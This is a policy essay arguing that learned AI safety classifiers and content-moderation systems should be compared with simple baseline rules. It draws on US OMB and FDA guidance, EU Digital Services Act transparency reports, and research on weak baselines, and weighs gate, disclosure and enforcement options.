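OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum from the White House budget office, set conditions for federal agencies that use AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. An agency first had to write down the expected benefit, preferably in measurable terms such as shorter waiting times or less risk to life. If it couldn't measure the benefit, it had to show that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies", which could include a written rule. Agencies that could measure the benefit did not have to make this comparison, so the clause would rarely have applied to a safety classifier, whose benefit is usually easy to measure, for example by counting the harmful requests it catches.

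OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that memorandum, and agencies must now assess the expected benefit of "high-impact" AI against "existing agency processes". Those processes include a simple rule only if the agency already uses one. Suppose an agency's staff catch 20% of threatening messages, a guard model catches 75%, and a written rule that nobody has tried would catch 60%, all with the same number of false alarms. The assessment would report a gain of 55 points but would not show that the rule could have provided 40 of them.

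The 2025 memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency mainly relies on it to block or hide protected speech. A system that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, but a word-count classifier does, because its weights are learned and the memorandum treats no system as too simple to qualify. An agency can therefore avoid the impact assessment by replacing a guard model with a keyword list. This gives agencies a reason to try simple methods, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to test the keyword list, which may block just as much legitimate speech.

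*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software for doctors and nurses is not regulated as a medical device. The software must meet four legal criteria. The fourth is that the doctor or nurse can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. FDA suggests that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language. A complex or secret model can qualify if the developer explains enough, and the guidance doesn't recommend comparing it with a simpler method.

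In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because nobody has time to review its reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't said which decisions are urgent. A guard model that blocks requests automatically would fail a similar test however simple it was, so the test is better suited to tools that advise human reviewers. The incentive to build readable tools is worth copying more widely, though. FDA doesn't ban software that fails the criterion but regulates it as a device, so developers of readable tools get lighter oversight.

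### Accuracy figures with nothing to compare them with

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and other intermediaries. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, providers that moderate content automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" at least once a year. Most small firms are exempt. The duty has applied since February 2024, according to the European Commission. Article 15 doesn't require providers to report how accurate a simpler method would have been.

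Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in a new standard format, which eight social networks published for the second half of 2025. The format calls for accuracy, precision and recall. These three figures are enough to work out how a trivial rule would have done, provided that they all describe the same items. If s is the share of items that break the platform's rules, then

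1 − accuracy = s × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts false alarms. For YouTube's moderation of user content, the reported figures give 0.0108 = s × 0.9987, so about 1.1% of the items broke the rules. A system that removed nothing would have been right about the other 98.9%. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to other platforms.

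| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Items that break the rules | Accuracy of a trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 98.9%, removing nothing |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% | At least 99%, removing nothing |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 75%, removing everything |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 96%, removing everything |
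| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | – |

YouTube's system made only about 14 more correct decisions per million than removing nothing would have. By TikTok's figures, removing everything would have been more accurate than using its system, perhaps because TikTok measured accuracy mostly on posts that had already been flagged. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because a system with its precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate, and Snapchat reported a lower accuracy. X is the only one of the five platforms whose system is clearly more accurate than a trivial rule, such as removing everything or removing nothing. A platform could add the trivial rule's accuracy to its report in seconds, and readers would then see that YouTube's 98.9% is almost the same as the accuracy of removing nothing.

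The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* presents the new format as a way to compare platforms easily. The format has helped, since this calculation requires precision and recall. But Trujillo and colleagues found that even these very large companies often didn't follow the instructions. The platforms were supposed to give results for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did. The reports also conflict with a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database had 0.15 million.

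In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy partly blames the missing metrics on how officials chose which statistics to require. In 2020 the Commission asked companies which statistics they already published, and the final list closely resembled their answers. Davy, a former data scientist on a company's safety team, reports that such teams routinely use precision and recall internally. Officials who asked AI developers which baselines they already publish might likewise end up with a rule that changes nothing.

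### What developers publish

Developers usually compare a new classifier with what they might otherwise have used. Anthropic compared Claude Code's command classifier with human testers and its newest jailbreak defences with older classifiers, while Google compared its probes with a prompted Gemini model. These comparisons help a developer choose between options it already has, but none of the three included a points rule or a word-count classifier.

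Independent comparisons can also lack a simple baseline. Artificial Analysis ran specialist classifiers on 7,232 prompts, working with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models compared. It reported F1, recall, the share of safe prompts allowed and the time each model took. It notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models. The only baselines it added were two prompted language models. A keyword list would have run without a graphics processor and shown how many of the prompts were easy.

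These few examples can't show how often developers leave out simple baselines, and some developers do include them. *Baszta* reports a word-count classifier's results beside those of its language model, even though the gap between the two was small on one average. Sadhu and colleagues promised in advance to publish their margin and did so when it turned out to be zero.

Anthropic already has the dangerous commands that its Claude Code testers saw, so someone could make the missing comparison within a day by writing a dozen rules and running them on those commands. Whoever writes the rules must not see the commands first, because anyone can write a rule that blocks a command they have already read.

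### Weak baselines in another field

Researchers who compare their own method with a baseline often choose a weak one, even when no law depends on the result. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids more quickly. Standard programs already solve these equations, so a neural network is useful mainly if it gives an equally good answer faster. They found 82 articles that compared the two, 76 of which claimed that machine learning did better. In 60 of those 76 articles (79%), the baseline was weak.

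McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can run much faster if it is allowed to be less precise, so a fast, rough neural network has to face a fast, rough version of the program.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method, since some are orders of magnitude faster than others.

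Without the first rule, a researcher could seem to show that a program is faster than itself by running it at two levels of precision. Likewise, a safety classifier tested at two thresholds can seem to have better recall than itself. The second rule would mean comparing a classifier with the best short baseline rule someone can write, instead of the first one that comes to mind.

The researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method won seven, and machine learning won the other three by less than the original articles had reported. In one case, a neural network that had seemed 24 times faster than a standard method was ten times slower than a better standard method. Across the review, articles with strong baselines tended to claim smaller gains.

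Researchers also tended not to mention failures. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80% said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared these with 60 articles on a kind of neural network known to be slower than standard programs, and only 8% of those mentioned speed in the abstract. Developers who can choose whether to publish a margin may do the same, and the published margins would then make learned classifiers look better than they are.

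This evidence comes from one branch of physics, and McGreivy and Hakim judged the baselines themselves. They blame weak baselines on a lack of expertise in the standard methods and a culture that rewards positive results. They stress that most researchers mean well, and their evidence doesn't show that anyone cheated. A safety team may also lack expertise, because people who are good at training language models may have little practice in writing short rules. A legal requirement would add a financial reason to write a weak baseline.

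### Ways to lose on purpose

A developer could follow the rule and still make its baseline lose. It could train the word-count classifier on fewer examples than its learned classifier, or compare the two at different false positive rates. It could also choose a test that suits its learned classifier. For example, it could report results only on closely matched pairs of texts, like those on which word counts failed in *The Entanglement Wall*, and truthfully say that it had used a hard test. Readers would also need to know whether the word-count classifier had trained on similar pairs.

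A deployer can also avoid the comparison by calling the classifier a pilot or getting a waiver. Under OMB's 2025 memorandum, a small, short pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves it. The same officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work. These exceptions are reasonable, since an agency can't measure real-world results before trying a system. The memorandum limits abuse by requiring agencies to publish a summary of every waiver and its justification. A baseline rule could do the same and set an expiry date for pilots so that they can't continue for years.

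### Keeping the baseline strong

The easiest safeguard is for a standards body to publish the exact settings of a word-count classifier, which each developer would train on the same examples as its own model. Training takes seconds or minutes, and an auditor can repeat it to check the result. Developers couldn't weaken the baseline by tuning it badly, though they could still choose favourable examples. The baseline would show when a test is easy and set a minimum for a points rule to beat, although it wouldn't be fully readable itself.

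People could read a public reference rule and use it to compare products, as they do with NEWS for hospital warning tools. Agents' commands are the most promising place to try one, because deleting files and reading passwords look much the same in every product. Rules for conversation would be harder to share, since companies differ in what they allow. A reference rule also needs regular updates. If nobody revised it for two years, new kinds of attack would get past it, and every classifier's margin over the rule would grow even if no classifier improved.

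An outside team has less reason to build a weak baseline, particularly if its pay depends on how well the baseline does. A developer or regulator could offer a prize for the best rule that fits on one page, much as Anthropic paid people to break its classifiers. McGreivy and Hakim similarly propose that funding agencies set challenge problems with clear measures of success and either a standard baseline or none. Outsiders would need labelled examples, but a company can't release its users' conversations or requests for help with biological weapons in a public contest, so vetted contractors would have to do the work that requires such data.

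If the developer builds the rule itself, it can at least commit to a fixed effort, such as two people for five days, and save each day's draft. Suppose the drafts catch 30% of harmful requests after one day, 48% after three and 55% after five. The rule is still improving, so the developer stopped too early, and the classifier's measured margin over the rule is probably too large. If the last two drafts instead catch 54% and 55%, more work would probably add little. An auditor can check this record fairly easily, although a team that wanted the rule to do badly could save deliberately poor drafts.

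Hidden test data prevent both sides from fitting their methods to the answers. An independent body could keep the test and run both methods on it. Keeping the test hidden is harder when the classifier exists only as an online service, since sending it the test prompts reveals them to the company. Both of OMB's memoranda let agencies test a system by querying it or by giving the vendor evaluation data. This is practical, but it exposes the test data, so the body would have to replace some of the prompts after every test.

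McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan for an experiment and agrees to publish the result whatever it turns out to be. A regulator could approve the baseline, the test and the margin before the developer runs anything, then publish the outcome. Approval in advance removes most of the benefit of choosing a convenient comparison afterwards, and it can be combined with any of the other protections.

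### A gate, a published figure or a limited gate

A requirement could take one of three forms. A general gate would block any learned classifier that fails to beat its baseline. A duty to publish would allow the classifier but make the developer report the margin between it and the baseline, much like Rudin's weaker proposal. A limited gate would apply only where a classifier acts against people by itself, such as by closing accounts or blocking users, or where the stakes are otherwise high. The table applies each form to some of the comparisons already described.

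| Case | General gate | Published figure | Limited gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's deterioration index, which did worse than NEWS | Stops it | Warns hospitals before they buy it | Stops it, if the gate covers patient care |
| Sadhu and colleagues' compliance detector, which tied with word counts overall | Stops it | Lets users weigh the tie against its low cost | Allows it as an aid to reviewers |
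| Wang and colleagues' probes, which narrowly beat Naive Bayes on familiar data | Allows most of them, unless the required margin is large | Suggests that the test was too easy | Allows most of them, unless the required margin is large |
| Llama Guard, which lost to MoJE on familiar data and won on new data | Depends on which data the developer uses | Shows the reversal, if the developer reports both | Depends on which data the developer uses |

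The gate works best for Epic's index, where the baseline was strong, the test was large and both tools did the same job. It works badly for Llama Guard, because a gate that used the familiar collections would have rejected it in favour of a detector that failed on the new ones. A gate would also have passed most of Wang and colleagues' probes, which failed on unfamiliar data. Publishing the near-tie is more useful there, provided someone asks why the two results are so close.

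All three designs require the developer to build a baseline. If two people spend five days on it and each costs $1,000 a day, the first comparison costs $10,000 plus the cost of labelling the test, and later ones cost much less. A gate is more expensive because the result has to be precise enough to justify stopping a product. That can take more than a thousand harmful test requests, while a developer that only has to publish the result can use a few hundred and report a wide interval. A gate can also delay or block a better classifier, which in some products would cost far more than the test.

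The limited gate avoids much of this expense, but someone has to decide which uses it covers. OMB's 2025 memorandum offers tested wording, which defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees it. A company could still claim that its classifier merely informs a decision, even if its reviewers accept every recommendation. Regulators could check this by asking how often reviewers overrule the classifier. If reviewers do so in only 3 of 10,000 cases, the classifier is probably making the decisions.

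"High stakes" alone is a poor test of when the requirement should apply. It covers account closures, where a readable rule is valuable, but also weapons filters, where few people would accept more missed requests to get a readable rule. A pre-deployment requirement based on what happens to the blocked user would cover account closures and could leave weapons filters under a duty to publish instead.

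McGreivy and Hakim suggest a compromise for scientific journals that would also suit safety classifiers. Journals would reject an article for comparing its method badly with the baseline, but not for failing to beat it. A regulator could similarly require a developer to complete a proper comparison before deploying a classifier, then allow deployment whatever the result. The developer would then gain much less from choosing a weak baseline, because a classifier that only tied with the baseline could still go on the market. It might still prefer a large margin to advertise.

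### Who would enforce it

Enforcing the requirement takes someone with the power to stop a deployment. OMB's memorandum gives this job to the agencies, which must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The independent reviewer it requires works for the same agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. The Federation of American Scientists observes that leaving so much to individual agencies makes consistent implementation harder. The memorandum also covers only AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so it doesn't apply to a company that screens its own customers' requests.

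In the EU, regulators have stronger powers over private developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules for how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models, which have been in force since August 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts, obtain access to a model and begin proceedings that may end in a fine. The experts could measure a classifier against a baseline only if they tested the model together with its safeguards. Details of this comparison would fit naturally in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law.

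A duty to publish is easier to enforce because an official can see at once whether a figure is missing, but checking that the figure is right takes more work. Zornetta (2026) reports that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and considers the independent audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act one of the Act's most important innovations. An auditor of safety classifiers would need to rerun the baseline on the developer's data and read the rule itself, including any part the developer keeps from the public.

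Customers can ask for a baseline without waiting for a law. A hospital buying a warning system can ask how it compares with NEWS on the hospital's own patients, and a company buying a guard model can run the fixed word-count recipe on a sample of its own traffic. Large customers can make the comparison a condition of the contract. This doesn't help users of a chatbot whose developer builds its own classifier, because nobody outside the company buys the classifier or has the data to test it.
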